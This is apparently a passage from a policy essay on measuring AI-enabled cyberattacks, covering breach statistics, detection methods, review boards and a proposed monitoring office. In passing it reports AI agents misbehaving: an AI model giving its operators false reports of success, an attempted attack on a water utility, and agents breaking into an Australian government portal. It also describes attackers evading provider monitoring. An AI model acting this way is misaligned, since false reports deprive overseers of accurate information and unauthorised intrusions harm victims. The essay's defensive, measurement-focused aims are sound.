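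For attention to explain the whole increase, businesses must have reported no more than one breach in nine during the spring and every breach in October. The low reporting rates in American surveys make the spring figure conceivable, but it is very unlikely that businesses reported every breach in October. The largest breaches are stronger evidence of a real rise, because reports of them increased more than reports of smaller ones, even though a company that has lost the data of more than a million people would find it hard to stay silent in any month. Daily figures would also help, because a jump caused by the commission's warning should begin after 7 October.

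**Businesses may also have changed what they report.** The commission used the same category for every month, but that category includes leaks that a business only suspects. The share of reports in which the number of people affected was unknown rose from 6% to 24%, so businesses may have been reporting sooner or on weaker evidence. Without those reports, the daily rate still rose more than sevenfold.

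The most important complication is probably that several businesses may report the same attack. The commission notes that a contractor and its client may both do so. In early October, a ransomware attack on the cloud company IDC Frontier affected 495 companies and local governments, according to the news report *IDCFクラウドのランサム被害、495社のうち194社でバックアップ取り出し可能に 第6報で提供再開* (春夏冬, 2026). Nobody has published how many of them filed reports. Even if all 495 had been businesses and had reported by 16 October, the other 335 reports would still be nearly four times the spring rate. Attacks on other shared suppliers could account for some of those 335.

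Multiple reports of the same attack may inflate later figures much more. A single attack on the software company Plaid on 13 November led to breaches at about 2,200 companies, according to *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026). If each company filed a report, that one attack would produce more reports than the commission received between April and mid-October.

The same article describes a survey by MM Research Institute, a private company, that counted breaches at firms providing cloud-based services to other businesses. There were fewer than 10 a month until the summer and 52 in November. Because the survey counted breaches at the providers, reports from their clients can't explain the increase, though greater publicity might explain some of it.

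**Late reports** could have added earlier attacks to October's count. Businesses must report a breach within three to five days of discovering it, according to *Double Trouble* (2026), but they may discover it months after the intruder got in. The commission counts each report in the month it arrives, so if a company found a July attack in its old logs in October and reported it then, the attack would count toward October's total.

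Reports of leaks that didn't involve hacking would be the best available control series, because they should also have risen if businesses had simply become more willing to report. The commission received 6,101 breach notifications of all kinds between April and June, 25.7% above the average of the previous four quarters, according to MLex's *Japan sees rise in data-breach notifications in April-June, PPC says* (2026). Reporting was therefore growing before the surge, but much too slowly to produce a ninefold rise. A similar figure for October would show whether that growth had suddenly accelerated. It wouldn't detect increased attention to hacking alone, so a count of separate attacks would still be more useful.

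A population denominator matters less here, because the number of businesses in Japan hardly changes between spring and October.

The rise in breaches is very likely real and large, although the number of separate attacks probably rose less than ninefold. The evidence for AI's role is much weaker. *Double Trouble* reports that AI tools are thought to have helped with many of the breaches, but the commission's table doesn't record whether AI was involved. ARTEX was spreading at the time and is a plausible cause of some of the breaches.

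### Noticing a change early

By October, the change in Japan was obvious without statistics. A cumulative sum, a method from industrial quality control, can detect smaller changes that last for several months. An analyst chooses an expected count and adds an allowance for ordinary variation. Each month, the analyst adds any excess over that level to a running total or subtracts any shortfall, resetting the total to zero if it becomes negative. A total above a set threshold triggers an alarm.

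The average for April to June was about 171 reports a month. With an allowance of 15, only reports above 186 add to the total:

| Month | Reports | Difference from 186 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | 166 | −20 | 0 |
| May | 163 | −23 | 0 |
| June | 185 | −1 | 0 |
| July | 212 | +26 | 26 |
| August | 235 | +49 | 75 |
| September | 303 | +117 | 192 |

A threshold of 60 would have triggered the alarm at the end of August, a month before the October surge. The public didn't see these monthly figures until late October, when the commission first released preliminary statistics of this kind.

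This example makes the method look better than it is, because it uses a baseline and threshold chosen after the event. Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) gives 1,256 incidents for the previous fiscal year, or about 105 a month. With that baseline, the alarm would have sounded in May. These reports also come in clusters when a supplier is attacked, so a low threshold would produce many false alarms. And the method can only show that the count has changed, so the analyst still has the same list of possible explanations.

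Reporting delays can hide a real change or create a false one. Suppose intruders break into 100 organisations every week. Victims report 40% of the break-ins within one week, 70% within two, 90% within three and all of them within four. A chart of reported break-ins by the week they happened would show 100, 90, 70 and 40 for the latest four weeks, and an official might wrongly announce that attacks were falling.

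Analysts can correct for reporting delays by dividing each recent count by the share of reports that has usually arrived by then. If 40% usually arrive within the first week, the latest week's 40 reports imply a total of 100, which is correct. But if a new law made victims report 60% of break-ins within the first week, analysts would divide 60 reports by the old 40% and get 150, a 50% rise even though the number of attacks hadn't changed.

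Counting reports by the date they arrive, as the Japanese commission does, avoids these incomplete weeks but makes a backlog look like a surge. To tell the two apart, an analyst needs the date of each break-in as well as the date of the report. But a victim who discovers an intruder months later may no longer have the logs that show when the break-in began.

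## What would a better surveillance system look like, and who would run it?

Many of the doubts about the British and Japanese figures arise because the underlying records were made for other purposes. An agency that wanted a reliable count would have to choose and combine signals deliberately. The table rates the four signals on six of the CDC's attributes. The ratings are judgements, because nobody has measured most of these attributes for AI-enabled attacks.

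| | Logs and scans | Honeypots | AI companies' reports | Incident databases and mandatory reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sensitivity** | Medium: noisy frameworks leave many traces, but many victims keep poor logs | Low: attackers who choose their targets rarely visit | Low: a company can't see models that run elsewhere | Low: a victim must notice the attack, recognise the AI and report it |
| **Predictive value** | Mixed: high for traces of a known framework, low for speed | High if the decoy tests for AI, because ordinary scripts fail the test | High: the log records the model's own work | Low: databases repeat news stories, and reporting forms don't ask about AI |
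| **Timeliness** | High: Microsoft published its findings 6 days after the ConnectWise attack | Medium: decoys record attacks at once, but analysts may not recognise them | Low: publication has often taken weeks or months | Mixed: databases can lag by months, while EU law requires many victims to report within 24 hours |
| **Representativeness** | Low: the best records come from organisations that buy protection | Low: decoys mostly attract indiscriminate attackers | Low: each company describes a selection of its own customers | Low for databases, medium for mandatory reports, which cover many sectors |
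| **Acceptability** | Medium: companies keep logs anyway but hesitate to share them | High: decoys have no real users or victims | Low: a report reveals that a product helped a criminal | Low: victims fear lawsuits and bad publicity |
| **Stability** | Medium: computers keep recording, but detection rules change | Medium: owners can leave decoys unchanged, but attackers learn to recognise them | Low: companies can stop publishing, and attackers can go elsewhere | Low: news coverage fluctuates, and the American reporting rule is unfinished |

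Honeypots complement AI providers' logs because they can catch agents that run on the attacker's own hardware, where no provider can see them. The logs can in turn reveal campaigns against chosen targets that never touch a honeypot. Victims' logs are also a useful check on a provider's, which can contain false reports of success, as Claude's output to its operators did in 2025.

All four signals can miss the same attack. Suppose a careful intruder runs an open-weight model privately and uses a stolen password to enter the network of a small clinic that keeps few logs. No AI provider sees the requests, the intruder touches no decoy, and the clinic reports nothing because it hasn't noticed the attack.

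An agency gains less from adding signals if they all miss some of the same attacks. Suppose it has four signals, each of which finds 30% of attacks. If their misses were unrelated, the four together would find 76%. But if 40% of attacks are invisible to every signal, and each signal finds half of the rest, each still finds 30% while the four together find only 56%. Adding more signals of the same kind could never raise that above 60%.

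### Will the view get worse?

Jan Wehner's essay *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* predicts that the gap will widen. Wehner published it in The Attack Surface, an AI security newsletter, on 29 June 2026, shortly before ARTEX appeared. Wehner expects defenders to collect more data as attacks become more common, but to lose sight of the most advanced ones.

The forecast depends mainly on attackers leaving providers that monitor their customers. Wehner suggests they might leave because open-weight models are cheaper, safeguards are inconvenient, and most attacks may not need the best models. Wehner also expects models to get better at hiding their traces, and criminals to move their discussions from forums to private channels.

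Some evidence for this comes from the autumn of 2026. Most ARTEX attackers seem to have found cheap DeepSeek models good enough, and at least one switched to Chinese models after Anthropic's safeguards interrupted the work. Egan and Nie also cite older tests by a US government centre, in which a DeepSeek model was 12 times more likely than two leading American models to follow malicious instructions.

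Other evidence suggests many attackers will stay. Riskier users made up a growing share of the banned accounts Anthropic studied, so not all dangerous customers had left by March 2026. The group that attacked more than 200 organisations in October used a second commercial model alongside DeepSeek.

Defenders can also recognise a framework without seeing the model behind it. Greig reports that Amazon linked Cairn, another framework, to Chinese hackers who breached several universities in Asia, and that Google saw it used against American aerospace companies. Wehner worried that developers might stop publishing such tools, leaving researchers with less to study. The maker of HexStrike withheld parts of that framework for fear of misuse, but anyone can still study the many copies of ARTEX.

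The forecast looks about right for providers' logs but too pessimistic, so far, about overall visibility. Researchers learned a lot about AI-enabled attacks in late 2026, mostly because attackers were noisy and left their consoles open. That carelessness may not last, so an agency would do better to spend public money on signals that work whichever model an attacker uses.

### Boards to investigate the worst attacks

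From 2022 to 2025, the United States had a Cyber Safety Review Board that investigated serious cyber incidents. Its members came from federal agencies and private companies. In 2023, Chinese state-backed hackers broke into Microsoft's cloud systems and got into US officials' email accounts. The board investigated and blamed "a cascade of Microsoft's avoidable errors". According to Egan and Nie, Microsoft accepted responsibility and said it was working on all 16 of the board's recommendations.

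The board also had part-time members, few resources and no power to subpoena testimony or evidence. The Trump administration dissolved it in early 2025. By then it had helped inspire an Australian counterpart, the Cyber Incident Review Board, which investigates major incidents without assigning fault.

Egan and Nie propose an AI Security Review Board that would correct these weaknesses. It would have its own budget, subpoena power, and full-time members from government, industry and civil society who understand how AI models behave, and it would publish its findings. After the 2025 campaign, outsiders had only Anthropic's account. Such a board could have obtained logs from both Anthropic and the victims, and established how often people stepped in and how many intrusions succeeded.

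The case for the old board rests largely on its Microsoft investigation. A promise to adopt 16 recommendations is encouraging, but it doesn't show that Microsoft's customers became safer. A board that spends months on each incident also can't count thousands of them. Similarly, a health department team sent to investigate one outbreak may learn exactly how that outbreak started without finding out how many others there are.

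In September, Senator Ed Markey introduced a bill to create a similar body, the Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations. *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes a board of five members, appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate, who would serve five-year terms. No more than three could be from one party. The board could subpoena witnesses and would examine attacks by AI agents that affect federal systems or critical infrastructure, as well as "near misses."

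Reports of near misses would be especially useful for surveillance, because laws that cover only serious harm leave out failed attempts like Claude's at the Monterrey water utility. The bill would also stop the board from assigning legal fault, which might make companies more candid. Egan and Nie put more weight on accountability. Candor and accountability conflict to some extent, because a company that expects public blame has a reason to tell investigators as little as possible.

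A third proposal followed in November. *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the bill would also add safeguards for the federal government's own AI agents and strengthen coordination between CISA and technology companies.

### Making AI companies report sooner

Some legislators would rather start by requiring AI developers to report dangerous capabilities. A House bill introduced in June would apply this requirement to developers of the most advanced models, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). These reports could give earlier warning of what attackers might soon be able to do, but they wouldn't show how many attacks were happening.

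An incident in Australia supports requiring reports of attacks as well. In June 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into a statistics portal used by Services Australia, the government's social services agency. OpenAI learned of it in August. According to Johnson, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the company notified him only on 10 September, by sending its findings to a general government inbox.

The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, calls the timing and method of disclosure in this case inadequate. It recommends that the government consider mandatory AI safety reporting with deadlines, which would cover cyber incidents caused by AI agents.

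The review also criticises the government, whose procedures for cyber incidents work well for malicious attacks but were not designed to recognise an incident like this one. Officials weren't sure how novel it was, so they didn't consider the wider implications early. A reporting deadline would have shortened only the first delay. To shorten the second, officials would have needed a case definition with a category for agents that attack without anyone intending it, and a rule about whom to tell.

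American legislation may be slow. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of the 11 AI bills House committees approved over the summer had reached the House floor by mid-September. One of them would require AI developers to report incidents and undergo outside audits. The November elections may change the odds, and Geller (2026), in *What to expect from Democrats’ cybersecurity agenda in Congress*, expects the new Democratic majority to have many chances to push new policies. But the parties still disagree about what is needed. At a hearing on 2 December, Democrats signalled that they wanted new safeguards for AI companies, while Republicans complained that the government wasn't enforcing existing laws (Johnson, 2026, *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*).

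### Pooling what companies already know

The main institution Wehner proposes is an Agentic Cybersecurity Exchange. Governments would set it up along the lines of the Global Signal Exchange, which companies use to share signs of online fraud. AI providers, cloud companies and others that host AI agents would send it signs of attacks, and its staff would look for connections between them.

Suppose an attacker uses one provider's model to write malicious code, another's to interpret error messages, and a rented cloud server to run the attack. Each company sees activity that could be legitimate. If all three report the same server address within an hour, the exchange can recognise the reports as one attack and count it once instead of three times.

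The exchange would therefore help most with attacks that use several services. It would do little about attackers who run open-weight models on their own machines, unless those attackers rent a server or a victim reports the attack. DeepSeek would also have to join, or the exchange would lack records from a company whose models seem to be among attackers' favourites.

Forensic research could help with those private models. Wehner wants public agencies and foundations to fund tools that determine from a victim's logs whether an AI took part in an attack. The tools would first need a test in which people, scripts and AI agents attack the same network.

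Publicly funded honeypots would be the easiest of these proposals to start, because they don't need permission from victims. Wehner hopes that decoys designed for agents could provide lasting evidence of how common AI-enabled attacks are and what the attackers want. The evidence would mostly cover indiscriminate attacks, though.

### What governments have done so far

Official steps in late 2026 have mostly aimed to speed up warnings and reports. *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* (Zurier, 2026) describes Countershift, a six-step approach that the FBI's director, Kash Patel, publicised on 1 December. It aims partly to "streamline reporting" so that reports of intrusions quickly reach people who can respond. Skinner notes that four days later, the FBI asked victims to report attacks to its Internet Crime Complaint Center or a local field office. CISA has its own form,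 so a victim who follows both agencies' advice will report the same attack twice.

It isn't clear which agency would run a national count. CISA is the obvious candidate, since it will receive the mandatory reports and must publish quarterly findings from them, but the White House left it out of its new AI task force. In *As the White House touts its AI task force*, Geller (2026) cites experts who think the task force could struggle to work with critical infrastructure operators without CISA. The FBI has investigators and receives many reports, but some companies will hesitate to give routine data to a law enforcement agency.

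A small statistical office inside CISA, with no power to punish anyone, would probably work best. It would be like a modest version of the Bureau of Cyber Public Health Statistics that Shostack and colleagues want. A review board could investigate the most serious cases and pass its findings to the office, which would update its records. Congress should establish both by law, because a trend takes years to measure and the last board lasted only about three years.

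### A minimal design

The office could start with six components. The first is a **shared case definition**, such as the example given earlier. Each record would also show whether the attack succeeded.

**A sample of organisations** would help most with the gap that all four signals share. Health departments often choose a few clinics, called sentinel sites, to report in more detail than the rest. The office should choose its organisations at random within each sector and size group rather than rely on volunteers, who are likely to have better security. The office would pay these organisations to keep full logs, and would itself examine every intrusion they noticed.

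Suppose 1,000 such organisations notice 200 intrusions in a year, and examiners find AI in 20. The share is 10%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 15%. If the share doubled the next year, the interval would be about 15% to 26%, so the change would be fairly clear. In a single quarter with 50 intrusions and 5 involving AI, the interval would run from 4% to 21%, which is too wide for early warning. (Attacks through a shared supplier would widen all these ranges, because the intrusions wouldn't be independent.)

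Examiners should also search the logs of some organisations that noticed no intrusion. Otherwise the office would learn only about the intrusions that victims find.

Decoys and pooled provider reports would give earlier warning than the sample. The office would run the mix of fixed and changing decoys suggested earlier. Providers would report monthly in the same format, stating how many accounts they had investigated and when they had changed their classifiers.

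**Planted test attacks** would measure what the system misses. Buehler and colleagues suggest checking data quality with invented records whose true values the evaluator knows. The office could test its examiners similarly, using the hidden records of authorised attacks described earlier. It could also test whether staff notice and report attacks by running harmless ones on the networks of sampled organisations that agree to it, telling one senior person at each in advance.

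Some of the planted attacks should come from scripts and human testers, because the office also needs to know how often its examiners see AI where there is none. Suppose they recognise 15 of 20 planted AI attacks and wrongly identify AI in 1 of 20 others. If x of the 200 real intrusions involved AI, the examiners would be expected to report AI in:

0.75x + 0.05(200 − x) = 20

The solution is about 14 attacks. If the office had corrected only for missed attacks, it would have divided 20 by 0.75 and published an estimate of 27, nearly twice as high.

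But twenty tests of each kind are too few. One mistake in 20 is compatible with a false-alarm rate from about 1% to 24%, and at a 10% rate, all 20 of the real findings could be mistakes. The office would need hundreds of planted files, which it could build up and reuse. Simulations also can't reproduce the full variety of real events, as Buehler and colleagues caution, so the office would learn little from the tests about attackers who work in ways nobody has thought to simulate.

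The last component is a list of **thresholds tied to actions**, agreed in advance so that officials don't spend weeks deciding whether to act. The numbers here are only examples:

| What the office learns | What it does |
|---|---|
| Someone publishes a new agentic offensive framework | Tests it on an isolated network within two weeks and records its traces |
| One probable case involves a new framework | Searches the other sampled organisations' logs and asks providers about related accounts |
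| Probable cases appear at three unrelated organisations, or at one organisation and on decoys | Warns security companies and likely targets privately within a day |
| Confirmed cases appear in two sectors | Publishes an alert that includes the number of incidents examined |
| Examiners recognise far fewer planted attacks than before | Updates its methods and doesn't announce a fall in attacks until it has corrected the count |

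### Would this mean monitoring everyone who uses AI?

Providers already screen their customers' requests, but sending the results to a government office would be a further step. Providers' logs contain innocent customers' private work and sometimes data stolen from victims. Because attackers are rare, most customers flagged by a classifier could be innocent.

Public health has faced a version of this problem. Buehler and colleagues note that American states clearly have the power to require reports of certain diseases, but it is less clear whether, outside an emergency, they can demand data about people who show no evidence of having one. A similar limit would make sense for AI providers. A provider would report an account only after its own investigators had found evidence of an attack, and would send the techniques, dates and server addresses instead of the conversations. The office would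 receive some warnings later and would miss accounts that the provider never investigated. Those drawbacks seem acceptable, partly because heavier monitoring would give both attackers and law-abiding customers another reason to run models privately.

Companies also worry about liability and want the protections of the 2015 information-sharing law extended through 2035, according to DiMolfetta. But protecting companies that share data shouldn't excuse the failures they report. A provider that ignored an attack for months could still be sued based on other evidence.

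Published warnings can also help attackers, who can alter their tools to remove the traces described. The office could give detailed traces to security companies first and publish only general advice, but small organisations that don't use such companies would be worse protected. It could also publish the traces once a tool was in wide use among people unlikely to alter it. To test how well its methods work without the published traces, the office could plant attacks that use altered copies of the tool.

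### Should the money go to basic security first?

Many officials and experts would put additional money into ordinary defence. CISA's alert on AI frameworks recommends familiar measures. In *Governments ‘buying time’ in race between innovation, security, national cyber director says* (Starks, 2026), the US National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, argues that AI has revealed old weaknesses more than it has created new ones. The experts in Johnson's *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (2026) also think that established controls can largely contain the threat. In Australia, iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI* describes official advice to fix long-neglected fundamentals before an expected "vulnerability storm".

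Most organisations would gain more from fixing known weaknesses than from a national estimate of AI-enabled attacks. A clinic with unpatched servers, for example, would gain far more from patching them.

The two kinds of spending are on very different scales, though. If the office cost $10 million a year (an invented but plausible figure), the same money split among the roughly 316,000 organisations under CISA's proposed reporting rule would give each about $32. That wouldn't buy much security, but better information could help all of them decide which basic repair to make first.

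Skilled examiners may be harder to find than money. If each examination took 40 hours, 200 intrusions and 100 searches of apparently clean networks would occupy seven or eight full-time examiners. That is a small team, but Greig notes that incident-response firms told Reuters in November they were seeing 30% to 100% more breaches than a year earlier. Examiners who spend a week deciding whether a script or an agent broke into one network have less time to help other victims recover.

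AI agents could do some of the reading, as Wehner suggests, and the planted attacks would test both the agents and the human examiners. During a surge like the one in late 2026, the office could also examine a random half of the sampled intrusions and lend the remaining staff to victims. Its estimates would be less precise for a few months but still comparable with earlier ones.
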